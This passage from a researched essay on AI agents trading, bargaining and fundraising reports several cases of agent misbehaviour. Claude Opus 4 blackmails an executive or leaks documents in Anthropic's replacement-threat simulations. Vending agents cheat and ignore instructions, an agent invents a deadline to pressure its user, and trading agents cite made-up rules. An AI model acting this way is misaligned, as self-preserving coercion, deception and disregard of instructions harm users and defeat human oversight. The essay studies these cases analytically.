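| Aggressive instructions to seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Aggressive instructions to buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The price effects are substantial for a market where the median price was $12 and the average was $20.05. They are also zero-sum, so the price advantage would disappear if everyone switched to Opus.

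Two extra deals is also a large effect, since Haiku users made only about four per market. Most of the extra deals seem to have been purchases. Participants listed about eight items each, so raising the chance of selling each item by 6.6 percentage points adds roughly half a sale, leaving about one and a half purchases. Buying more is good for the user only if the items are worth having. In the market whose deals Anthropic honoured, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

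Participants were assigned models at random, but which items sold was not random. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates may overstate the effect on price if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals. Users would still benefit from an agent that finds a more eager buyer, but the estimates would then reflect more than haggling skill.

Raw averages are less reliable because they cover different items. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. dgallitelli takes the 30% difference as a sign that the stronger agents exploited the weaker ones, but a few expensive items could account for much of it. Among items that sold more than once, a Haiku buyer paid $2.45 more than an Opus buyer, less than half the raw difference of $5.55.

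An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 in one of the all-Opus markets, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38 in a mixed market. In the all-Opus market, the buyer's agent advertised for any kind of bike and said it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for about $75. The buyer's agent pointed out that the bike needed repairs and offered $55, and they agreed on $65 after the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference.

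Neither Opus agent bargained especially well. The buyer's agent revealed its budget before hearing a price, and the seller's agent then asked for $25 less than that budget. The $27 gap between the two sales is about ten times the average effect of having Opus as the seller, so the bike is not a typical example.

Opening prices may explain part of Opus's advantage. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

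Simulations with models from other companies gave similar results. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger versions of Qwen got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, weaker sellers in that study lost up to 14% of their profit. Zhu and colleagues also found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. In Project Deal the two effects were about equal, but the ranges are too wide to show that the studies disagree.

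*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) tested 18 models as buyers facing simulated suppliers and scored each by the share of the bargaining range it kept. A buyer that accepted every opening quote would score 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 lowest at 0.596. Scores varied four times as much between models as between types of supplier. The agents almost always reached a deal, so they differed in the price they got.

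### Instructions to bargain hard

About 41% of participants asked their agents to bargain aggressively, according to dgallitelli. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Others asked their agents to be nice to colleagues.

Negotiating aggressively doesn't seem to have helped sellers or buyers much. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item than other sellers, but in their interviews they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic took the asking prices into account, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid slightly more than other buyers, if anything.

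Anthropic concludes that the choice of model mattered much more than the instructions, but Project Deal alone only weakly supports this. Participants chose their own bargaining style and kept it in all four markets, so Anthropic could not compare an aggressive participant with the same person using a gentler style. The estimates also have wide ranges, and aggressive buyers might save as much as $3.30 an item, more than the estimated benefit of having Opus. Finally, Anthropic had Claude judge from the interviews who was aggressive, and any mistakes it made would tend to hide a real effect.

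An asking price is also an instruction to the agent, so if sellers who asked for more received more, what people told their agents did matter, even if a tough tone added little.

Other research found a larger role for instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), agents bargained over cars on people's behalf. People's personality and gender helped predict their agents' results, although the agents knew neither. The researchers also found large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what one wants. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined the agents' prompts. According to dgallitelli, the competition included more than 180,000 negotiations, and warmth was associated with better results.

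The apparent conflict between these findings and Project Deal may come from how the prompts were written. In Project Deal, Anthropic built each agent's prompt from a participant's answers to an interviewer's questions. This may have evened out differences in skill that would matter if people wrote their own prompts.

Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), tested the point more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to find them another book. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. This is better evidence because Anthropic itself varied the instructions, though it covers only the instructions it tried.

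### A disadvantage that users did not notice

After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and rated them without knowing which model had represented them. On a fairness scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Participants were 0.22 points more satisfied with individual deals made by Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

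Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A sample this small could easily miss a real preference. If 61% of all users preferred the stronger model's results, a sample of 28 would reach the usual threshold for significance only about one time in six. The similar fairness scores are more striking, but they could hide an advantage if the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller. Opus's sales would then have pulled its average one way and its purchases the other.

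Even so, users were unlikely to notice much. A user represented by Haiku made about two sales and two purchases per market, so worse prices cost them about $10 in total. The four sets of results also contained different items, and getting a book they really wanted could easily matter more to someone than $10. Project Deal's participants still had an unusually good chance of spotting a bad deal, because they could compare four versions of the same week, whereas an ordinary user sees one price and has to guess what a better agent would have got.

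Anthropic found that the market in Project Swap fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the participants, rather than because of how they traded. Participants ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic still considers this surprisingly good, given how short the agents' conversations with participants were.

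People can also misjudge which kind of help serves them best. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with different kinds of AI assistance. More people preferred an adviser that suggested moves (44%) than a delegate that acted for them (19%), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only with the delegate, because people often changed or ignored the advice. The study is a reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of how well an agent bargains, though a larger group total doesn't mean that every member gained.

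### Markets that nobody honoured

Project Deal involved real belongings, but Anthropic did not honour the deals made in either market that included Haiku. No participant lost money by having the weaker model, and the $38 bike sale was never carried out.

Economists often pay people for only one of several rounds and don't reveal which until the end, so that participants have a reason to take every round seriously. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) used this method with 216 people, who each played two chip-trading games. A random draw decided which game determined the bonus. A player whose chips had risen in value from $10 to $14 in that game received the $4 gain plus a fixed $4.

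For participants, Project Deal resembled this method, because they learned which market was real only after the survey. But each chip game had an even chance of counting, whereas dgallitelli says Anthropic designated the market that would be honoured in Project Deal. If Anthropic chose an all-Opus market from the start, the mixed markets had no chance of being real.

This probably did little harm to the comparison between models. The chip traders made every offer themselves, so they needed a reason to concentrate in each game. Anthropic's participants made their main decisions in a single interview, which supplied the instructions for all four markets. Because one of the four would be real, participants had a reason to answer honestly for the mixed markets too, whether or not money can motivate the agents.

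The missing consequences matter more at the handover, because no buyer in the mixed markets could look at the bike, decide that the repairs would cost too much and refuse to pay. The estimates therefore measure the prices agents agreed on, and disappointed buyers might have rejected some of Opus's higher prices. The survey has a similar weakness. Participants had little reason to think hard about how they ranked the four sets of results, because the ranking didn't affect which set they would receive.

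### Colleagues with the same brand of agent

The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered. As colleagues, they may have set gentler terms than strangers would, and as employees of an AI company, they were probably more willing than most people to let an agent handle a sale. Anthropic also designed the experiment and analysed the results. According to dgallitelli, the company did not register its analysis in advance and has not released the data.

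The two models, Anthropic's frontier model and its smallest, differed widely in strength. Models of similar strength would probably differ by less than $2.68 an item. A comparison within one company's family of models also cannot show whether general capability or some feature of the company's training matters more. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes a simulation that tries to separate the two, with nine models and 2,160 baseline negotiations between buyers and suppliers. The prompts give the agents the rules and payoffs but not the best strategy. The researchers know that strategy from theory, so they can compare each model with its rivals and also with a fixed standard, which is impossible in a market for used belongings.

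Project Swap is the closest to a replication with real goods, but Anthropic also ran it, with its own employees and models. People could take home their books only once, so the trades in most of its dozens of re-runs were also not carried out.

Every agent in Project Deal bargained with another agent, and a person might have treated it differently. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled human earned about £0.07 more per two-player agreement than players labelled AI. Proposers also offered less to opponents labelled AI. In one version, proposers labelled human offered an average of 3.3 points to opponents labelled human and 2.4 to those labelled AI. An agent could therefore do worse against people than its bargaining skill would predict.

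Letting users approve deals would also change the results, but might not improve them. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) simulates negotiations in which agents can consult their users. In one example, an agent invents a two-minute deadline and threatens to close the deal unless its user objects in time. The user might then accept a bad price because their own agent gave them false information.

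Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and it warns that agents elsewhere may face prompt injection and attempts to extract private information. Extracting such information might take little effort. In the bike sale, the buyer's agent announced its $100 budget in a public advertisement, and it paid $65 only because the seller's agent didn't exploit that disclosure. Project Deal measured how agents divide the gains when both sides bargain in good faith. The 782 deals in its four markets provide little evidence about rare failures or about a seller who seeks out buyers that reveal their limits.

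## Whether results come from the model, its software, its helpers or its audience

Anthropic could credit the price differences in Project Deal to its models because it assigned the models at random and built every agent the same way. Most deployments lack these controls. An agent's result depends on its model, its scaffold, the people who help or distract it, and the public's response. Working out how much each contributed is the *attribution problem*.

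Suppose that an operator gives an agent a new model and a new scaffold at the same time. If *y*(model, scaffold) is the result, the total change is:

*y*(new, new) − *y*(old, old) = [*y*(new, old) − *y*(old, old)] + [*y*(new, new) − *y*(new, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of putting the new model in the old scaffold, and the second is the effect of then replacing the scaffold. Separating the two requires a run that pairs the new model with the old scaffold, or the reverse. Anthropic published no such run for its office shop, where models and tools changed together. Even with one, the size of each effect can depend on which change comes first, because a tool that makes up for a model's weakness helps a weak model more than a strong one.

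### From a user's instruction to a settled trade

DX Terminal Pro produced an unusually detailed record of the effects of a scaffold. All 3,505 of its user-funded agents ran on one model, Qwen3-235B. Barton and colleagues were assessing their own system, since they belong to the DX Research Group, which ran the event.

A user first set five controls, each on a scale from 1 to 5, for how often the agent should trade, how risky its tokens could be, how much to spend at a time, how long to hold and how widely to spread its money. The user could also write instructions in plain language, each with a priority and an expiry date. About every five minutes, the software combined the latest settings with current prices, the agent's holdings, its recent decisions and the rules of the event into a single prompt. The model had to return exactly one action: buy, sell or do nothing.

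A separate program then checked the answer. It rejected any trade that named a token outside the permitted list, exceeded the user's maximum trade size or could have gone through at too poor a price. Trades that passed went to the exchange, where each swap cost 2.3% in fees. The system logged every step, so the operators could trace a bad trade back to a vague instruction, a confusing prompt or a mistake by the model.

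The software called the model 7.5 million times, and the agents made roughly 300,000 blockchain transactions, so they traded in only about 4% of calls. Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of valid trades settled. That figure excludes answers the checks rejected, so it reflects the software's reliability more than the model's judgement.

Users' choices also mattered. An agent spent about 2% of its available ETH on a purchase at the lowest trade-size setting and about 95% at the highest. Users who specified when to sell or change settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as users who only asked their agents to outperform or pick winners. People who write precise instructions may also know more about trading, so this doesn't show that the instructions caused the profits.

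### A sentence about fees

Before the launch, the DX group revised its prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It tested versions on up to about 2,000 agents at a time and on 3,000 saved situations, where it could keep the market, the holdings and the user's settings fixed. These tests are much better evidence of cause and effect than the live event.

In one version, the sentence about the 2.3% fee on every trade was in the eighth paragraph, and agents cited fees in 3% of their written reasoning. The share rose to 74% when the group moved the sentence to the first paragraph, with the same wording, model and market.

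Agents then began to turn down trades because of the fees, which were the main reason for 32.5% of their decisions to do nothing. The group listed the fees next to the tokens' typical daily price moves of 10% to 50%, and the share of these decisions made mainly because of fees fell below 10%. This may not have made the agents better traders, because buying a token and selling it back costs about 4.5% in fees. An agent that did this ten times with its whole account would lose 37% if prices didn't move. The change brought the agents closer to what the operators wanted, but Barton and colleagues don't show that it earned users more money.

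The agents also made up rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2", and cited them in 57% of sell decisions in early tests. The share fell to 3% after the group removed law-like wording from the prompt, told the agents that their past decisions were not binding and forbade invented rules. Some of this improvement may be cosmetic, because an agent forbidden to cite made-up rules could still sell for the same bad reasons.

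Changes in what the agents did are more convincing evidence than changes in what they wrote. At regular intervals, the event eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders with the leading token. When this happened to the token DOGPANTS in testing, its price crashed and the agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid more. The group rewrote the prompt to explain the payout before the crash. The share of capital invested then rose from 42.9% to 78.0% in the affected test population.

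Numbers in the prompt caused a different problem. As loose guidance, the group had added a minimum rate at which agents should do nothing on each activity setting. The agents treated these rates as targets, and those on the highest activity setting traded in 8.3% of calls, less than the 10.7% on the middle setting. The controls worked again once the group replaced the numbers with comparisons. In the live event, trading rose from 2.8% of calls on the lowest setting to 16.8% on the highest.

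Qwen3-235B's excessive caution about fees and its panic selling both depended heavily on the prompt. An observer who had seen only one of these versions might have attributed either habit to the model itself.

Barton and colleagues conclude that reliability comes from the whole system around the model. Their event had only one model, so their closest measure of the model's contribution is an internal test of how often an agent correctly constructs a cryptocurrency swap. Claude 4 succeeded 87% of the time and Claude 4.6 96%. Adding the group's scaffold to Claude 4.6 raised its success rate to 99.9%.

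The better model removed 9 percentage points of failures, about 70% of the older model's total. The scaffold then removed another 3.9 points, nearly all of the failures that remained. Either could look like the more important cause, depending on whether the reduction is measured in points or as a share of failures. The scaffold might also have fixed many of the errors that the better model fixed, but the group doesn't report how the older model did with the scaffold.

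### Agents that bought together

On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents could not communicate, but they all received the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and price in the data that the next agents received. Agents also sold in waves. The largest wave consisted of 438 sales of one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds.

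Barton and colleagues count 3,878 selling cascades, which they define as at least ten agents selling the same token within ten minutes. If nearly all of the 300,000 transactions were trades, agents made an average of about eight trades per token every ten minutes, buys and sells together, so ten sales in a busy ten minutes could sometimes happen without imitation. The rush into FEET is stronger evidence of herding because it involved 45% of active agents.

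The cause of the herding is unclear. Human traders also buy assets that are already rising, so they might have done much the same. But these agents shared a model and most of a prompt, which probably made them more alike than human traders are. Even so, about 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it, because their settings, holdings and instructions differed.

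The operators could test these explanations by replaying their saved situations, hiding other agents' purchases from some copies of an agent and running other copies on different models. If agents still rushed into the same token without seeing each other's trades, imitation would not be the main cause.

### Prompt changes in other trading agents

Nof1 found similar problems while preparing Alpha Arena. Its early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them as oldest to newest even though the prompt explained the order, so they would have mistaken a rising price for a falling one. Nof1 fixed this by reversing the list. It also found that using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made the models hesitate or act inconsistently.

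Giving every model the same prompt doesn't create equal conditions. One model may cope with a badly ordered price list better than another, and the organiser may mistake this for better trading ability. Nof1 also used the highest reasoning setting for every model in the first season except Qwen3-Max, which won. The contest therefore compared particular model configurations, and it can't show whether Qwen3-Max would have done better or worse with reasoning switched on.

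*AlphaForgeBench* (2026) describes trading agents that buy and then immediately sell after small changes in wording or data. One proposed explanation is that most scaffolds lack limits traders commonly use, such as a minimum holding period. The benchmark avoids the problem by asking models to write a trading strategy that people can inspect, rather than choose one action at a time.

A prompt can also change an agent's returns without making it better at choosing investments. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed three periods of the US stock market with six models. Adding a rule to hold at least 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or weak reduced the share that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The share fell in all six pairs of runs.

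In an earlier test with three models, a set of risk rules that included this one raised returns by an average of 7.3 points (95% range −0.7 to 14.5). Most of the gain came from how much stock the agents held and when. Their individual decisions were right about as often as before. Someone looking only at returns could easily have mistaken the more cautious agent for a better stock picker.

Wang also ran the same models repeatedly, which nobody can do in a live market. Two runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, finished 5.2 points apart on average. The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 differed by 8.7 points. Comparing two prompts with one run each would therefore give little evidence of which was better, unless the effect was very large.

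### Taking the size of the bet away from the model

The agents in Wang's backtest followed a numerical cash rule, but those in Prediction Arena often ignored advice about risk in their prompts. Only the 15% cap, which the software enforced, worked there. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach further with Raven-Agent, a trading agent for Polymarket. Its language model estimates how likely an event is, and ordinary code determines whether to bet and how much.

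For a contract that costs *q* dollars and pays $1 if it wins, let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability of winning. The code ranks contracts by their expected return per month:

(*p*/*q* − 1) × 30/*T*

where *T* is the number of days until the outcome, with a minimum of one. It keeps at most four contracts. For each one, it stakes a quarter of the amount given by the Kelly criterion, a formula for the bet size that makes an account grow fastest in the long run if the probabilities are correct. With an account worth *W*, that is:

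stake = ¼ × (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*) × *W*

In March 2026, for example, a contract that would pay out if oil did not reach $100 by the end of the month cost 34.6 cents. The agent estimated an 82% chance that the contract would pay out. With those numbers, the formula gives a bet of 18.1% of the account, or about $1,812 out of $10,000. Other rules limit the total at risk and the amount bet on any one event, and they stop new bets after large losses.

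The developers tested these rules on a record of the agent's real decisions. They kept the forecasts and prices fixed and calculated what five rules would have earned.

| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return on stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looks underpriced | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| The same contracts, with more on those that look most underpriced | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
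| $10 on each contract that looks underpriced by more than 5 cents | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| Raven-Agent's selection, $10 each | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Raven-Agent's selection and stakes | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts were identical, so the differences in this table come entirely from the betting rules. An organiser who ranked models by profit could therefore reach very different conclusions about the same forecaster, depending on the rule used.

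It is much less certain whether Raven-Agent's rules would win again. Wang and colleagues give a 95% range of +3.8% to +30.0% for the best result, but their calculation treats the bets as independent. Bets on related events can fail together, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. A larger set of 132 trades with equal stakes returned 5.9%, with a range that includes zero.

The agent's forecasts were poor. Their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), was 0.329 on the full record and 0.258 on the trades the agent selected. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. An agent with such forecasts can still make money if market prices are even less accurate, but this agent's profit on 42 trades is weak evidence that it will.

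Agents in commercial use also provide some support for fixed rules. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, a study of six months of trading by two groups of agents, Barton and colleagues report that a simple exit rule set in advance beat every discretionary exit policy they measured. Better rules can limit the damage from poor forecasts, but the agents still showed no ability to predict the direction of prices.

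### Two fundraisers

The AI Village fundraisers depended even more on people. During the 30-day run in 2025, the agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. A year later, more capable agents raised $510 for Doctors Without Borders.

In 2025, anyone could join the agents' group chat, and visitors gave useful advice. For example, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank a donor at an email address it had made up, a person had to point out that the address didn't exist. Visitors also got agents to watch cat videos, make video games and give maths lessons in Spanish. The organisers introduced moderation earlier than planned. They also sometimes had to urge the agents to stop writing documents and do something else.

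The models contributed unequally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which AI Digest considers by far the best of the group, set up the first donation page, ran a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. GPT-4o kept pausing itself until the organisers replaced it on the 12th day. They also replaced two other models during the run, so even the 2025 total came from a changing group of models.

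According to Tekofsky, donations fell in 2026 mainly because fewer people were excited to follow the agents. Spectators had been the main source of money in 2025. The organisers had since closed the chat to humans, and by 2026 many people used AI agents at work, so a fundraiser run by agents was less novel.

This explanation is plausible because the amount raised equals the number of people who see the appeal, times the share who give, times the average gift. If the audience shrank to a fifth of its size and the agents persuaded twice the share of viewers to give, donations would still fall by 60%, assuming the same average gift. But AI Digest hasn't published audience figures for the two runs, so nobody outside it can check how much of the fall audience size explains.

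New rules probably contributed too. According to *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (gemini-3-1-pro, 2026), a post by one of the agents, the agents needed approval before contacting people who hadn't asked to hear from them. Several requests were still pending when the campaign had 12 donors. The organisers had reason to be careful. Gizmodo reports that in December 2025 the Village's agents sent the programmer Rob Pike an unsolicited email as a "random act of kindness", and that he reacted furiously.

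The agents also had the wrong target for weeks. They thought the previous year's total was $232, the amount on one donation page, and celebrated beating it. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a recap written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 that warns of possible inaccuracies, says they had raised $300 when an organiser corrected them. They might have tried harder or changed their approach sooner if they had known the real figure.

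The 2026 agents produced more and better material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. GPT-5.4 also lacked the habits of pausing and repeating itself that had held back earlier GPT models. But most of the promotion went to other AI agents rather than potential donors. On one small blogging platform for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds.

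The 2026 models were clearly more capable in general, as Tekofsky says. It is harder to judge whether they were better at raising money, because they had less chance to contact people and often focused on an audience unlikely to donate.

Closing the chat didn't remove human help entirely. A supporter with the username Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed it couldn't do. Minuteandone also reported broken links, suggested making a game and complained that a tool for generating thank-you letters was misleading. The agents acted on this advice, so the $510 isn't a pure measure of what they could raise alone.

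The second fundraiser could not have repeated the first even under the old rules. Reopening the chat would have restored one source of help, but the novelty that drew the 2025 audience was gone, and the charity and the models had changed.

### Designs that separate the causes

The simplest way to isolate the model's effect is to keep the scaffold fixed and swap models. Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena did this with real money, and LiveTradeBench did it with paper trading. Project Deal added random assignment. Barton and colleagues compared leading models as traders and could not distinguish the quality of their decisions over the period studied.

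A contest that runs every model in the same scaffold measures how well each model works in that scaffold. A prompt that developers have revised 24 times while testing one model may suit that model better than a model added later. Letting each developer adapt the scaffold to its own model would reduce this problem, but the contest would then also measure the developers' skill.

The opposite design keeps the model fixed and varies the scaffold. The DX group did this before its launch, but gave every agent the same scaffold during the live event. Raven-Agent's developers varied only the betting rules, and applied the variants only to past decisions.

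A few studies vary both. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, combined four scaffolds with five models and let them trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies for two months, at live prices but with simulated money. These are the returns on Tesla shares:

| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvestorAgent | 33.0% | 40.8% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.9% |
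| TradeAgent | −4.3% | −38.7% | 21.9% | −6.6% | −5.4% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% | −29.2% |
| DeepFundAgent | 13.9% | −5.5% | −8.0% | −15.4% | −7.0% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the scaffold mattered more than the model. In the Tesla results, differences between the scaffolds' averages account for about 71% of the variation, and differences between the models' averages for about 4%. The remaining 25% comes from particular combinations of model and scaffold, and from luck. For example, GPT-4.1 was the best model in InvestorAgent and the worst in TradeAgent, so these results don't identify a best model for every scaffold.

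HedgeFundAgent makes the scaffold look especially important. On each of the four assets, it had the same return with all five models, so changing the model apparently didn't change its trades. Without HedgeFundAgent, the scaffold's share of the variation falls to about 50%, and the model's rises to 10%.

The direction of prices also explains some of the scaffold effect. Tesla rose 47% during the two months, while HedgeFundAgent kept betting against the market. A falling price could have reversed the ranking without any change in skill. Repeating the experiment over several periods would show which differences last.

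Organisers need to record human help to measure its effect. The AI Village does this well. Willison could download what looked like full transcripts from its website when investigating the email to Pike. The DX group logged each user's instructions alongside the resulting trades. Nobody could intervene in Project Deal or the live season of Alpha Arena. Andon Labs has not published a full list of its interventions in its shops.

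A log shows that someone helped, but not what would have happened otherwise. Without the advice, GPT-5.4 might have taken another day to discover that it could open a YouTube channel, or might never have discovered it. Organisers could estimate this by restarting copies of the agent from just before the advice, withholding it, and counting how many find the solution. That works for testing whether an agent can find a feature on a website, but not for measuring donations, because organisers can't return the public to the same moment.

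Human teams with the same tools would show whether a task is hard for everyone or only for agents. The AI Village fundraisers had no human teams, but a trading contest run by the cryptocurrency exchange Aster came close to this comparison. According to ForkLog's *Human Team Defeated by AI in Aster Trading Tournament*, 70 people and 30 AI agents each received $10,000. The people lost about 32% overall, and the agents lost 4.48%. Aster's press release, published by The Daily Hodl as *Aster ‘Human Versus AI’ Live Trading Competition Season One Concludes* (2026), reports that 43% of the people and none of the agents had positions liquidated.

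This result may reflect the prize rules more than trading skill, though Aster presents it as evidence of the agents' better risk control. Aster covered all losses and let participants keep their profits, so people had a strong incentive to gamble. Someone who bet the whole account on a fair coin toss would have had an even chance of winning $10,000 and no chance of losing anything. A person won the contest with a profit of $13,650, and the best agent came eighth.

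A fairer comparison would make people bear part of their losses. For the AI Village, the organisers could hold several fundraisers in the same week, some run by agents and some by people, with the same accounts, working hours and rules on outreach. They could promote them all to the same audience as one public experiment. Donors might still give more to one group because they found it more interesting, so the organisers would also need to count the visitors to each page.

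## Whether money gives an AI agent a stake

Aster's prize rules encouraged its human traders to gamble, but the AI agents in the same contest owned nothing, so they had no use for a profit and a loss couldn't make them poorer. It is therefore unclear whether real money changes how an agent behaves. Experimental economists' theory of how payment motivates people helps show where money has an effect when the trader is a language model.

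### How payment controls what people want

The economist Vernon Smith proposed *induced value theory* in 1976 and developed it in his 1982 paper *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science*. It explains how experimenters can control what participants want by paying them. Suppose an experimenter promises to buy a participant's first token for $5, the second for $4 and the third for $3. The tokens are otherwise worthless. If tokens cost $3.50 in the experimental market, a participant who wants money will buy two, because buying a third would lose them 50 cents. The experimenter therefore knows the demand for tokens in advance and can check whether the market behaves as economic theory predicts.

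In *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, Smith (1980) points out that experimental tokens, like shares, are valuable only because of what their holders can claim. A participant who cannot exchange tokens for money has no more reason to buy them than an investor has to buy Chrysler shares that carry no claim on Chrysler's earnings.

Payment competes with other motives. One simple way to describe a participant is as someone who picks the action *a* that maximises

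*u*(*M*(*a*)) − *c*(*a*)

where *M*(*a*) is the payment, *u* is how much the participant values that amount of money, and *c*(*a*) covers everything else, such as effort or boredom. Payment controls the choice if three conditions hold, which Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on Smith's work, calls nonsatiation, saliency and dominance:

- *Nonsatiation* means that people always prefer more money to less, so *u* rises with *M*.
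- *Saliency* means that the payment depends on what people do, and that they understand how. A fixed fee for turning up is not salient.
- *Dominance* means that differences in payment outweigh differences in *c*. In two auction experiments that Smith described in 1980, traders earned a 5-cent commission on top of their profit, a common way to offset the effort of trading.

### An instruction in place of a payment

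An agent told to maximise profit does not meet the first condition in the way a paid person does, because it receives no money. It is like Smith's investor with no claim on Chrysler's earnings. It pursues a larger balance because it was instructed to, and perhaps also because its training rewarded similar behaviour.

Smith thought experiments that ask people to act as if their profits were real could be informative. But he expected the results to depend more on the particular experimenter, the participants and the complexity of the task than they would with real profits. Similarly, small changes to the prompts of Nof1's trading agents and those in DX Terminal Pro had large effects on how they traded.

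Instructions can greatly change an agent's apparent preferences without any money. In one simulation in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 could leak a company's confidential documents to a rival that shared its goal. Each of the eight goals tested conflicted with the company's plans. The model leaked the documents in 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84% when its goal was individual autonomy. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said that agents in his company's simulated vending business became more aggressive when told to care only about profit, and stopped cheating when told that only their ethics would be scored.

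Saliency, or how clearly an agent's balance reflects its decisions, depends on the scaffold and the market. The office shop's agent could change its balance by changing its prices, but at first it could not always see its costs, so it could not easily tell which sales lost money. In Alpha Arena, luck affected the balance so much that the balance was a poor measure of any one decision. Both problems would also weaken a paid person's incentives, and using real money fixes neither.

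Dominance is the most doubtful of the three. Andon Labs' shop agents gave discounts even when their instructions forbade it, so something outweighed the instruction. In another of Anthropic's simulations, Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of runs. Adding direct instructions against this lowered the rate to 37%, a large effect but far from full control. An experimenter who suspects that a payment is too small to motivate people can raise it, but this remedy isn't available for an agent, because putting more money in its account doesn't make it richer.

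This makes poor results harder to interpret. As Smith (2002) explains in *Method in Experiment*, a test of an economic theory also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as adequate payoffs and clear instructions. When people don't behave as predicted, the theory or one of those assumptions may be wrong. Similarly, the agent that ignored a $100 offer for a $15 six-pack may have failed to see the profit, which would be a failure of ability, or seen it and given it little weight, which would be a failure of motivation. The shop's accounts would look the same in either case.

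### Who bears the stake

Suppose an operator sends the same text to two copies of a trading agent, one connected to a real account and one to a simulated account. The model's answer depends only on that text and on chance, so the two copies will behave alike on average. Real money can affect the agent only by changing the text it receives later, for example when an order fails or a customer complains.

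Real money changes an agent's surroundings mostly through people who have something to gain or lose. A trader who knows more than the agent takes the other side of its bad orders. A customer who wants a free PlayStation forges a document. The users of DX Terminal Pro risked their own ETH, so they had reason to write careful instructions, and operators who could lose their capital set spending limits and checked large purchases. A deployment with real money therefore tests the agent in more realistic conditions, even if the money doesn't motivate the agent.

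However, the people with a stake are not always typical. Petersson told Latent Space that a machine in a public place would probably have been vandalised, so Andon Labs asked Anthropic for space in its office. That protected the stock but replaced the public with friendly and curious customers. He also said Andon Labs chooses projects largely by what would be fun. Such an operator loses money when a shop fails but gains publicity and research material, so it probably has less reason than an ordinary owner to close the shop. The newsroom vending machine was more than $1,000 in the red when its organisers gave it a newer model and carried on.

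An operator could try to give the agent something of its own to lose, such as its continued operation. In an Anthropic simulation, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 86 of 100 runs when emails revealed that a new model with the same goals was about to replace it. It never did so when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals. The replacement was fictional, so describing a stake was enough to change the model's behavior.

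### When the model called the scenario real

Real money could still change an agent's behavior indirectly, by helping to convince it that its actions have real consequences. The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from the same blackmail simulation.

Opus 4 played an agent called Alex that oversaw a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. It learned from the emails that the company would replace it that day and that Kyle, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the replacement. The emails implied, for example, that colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached in time.

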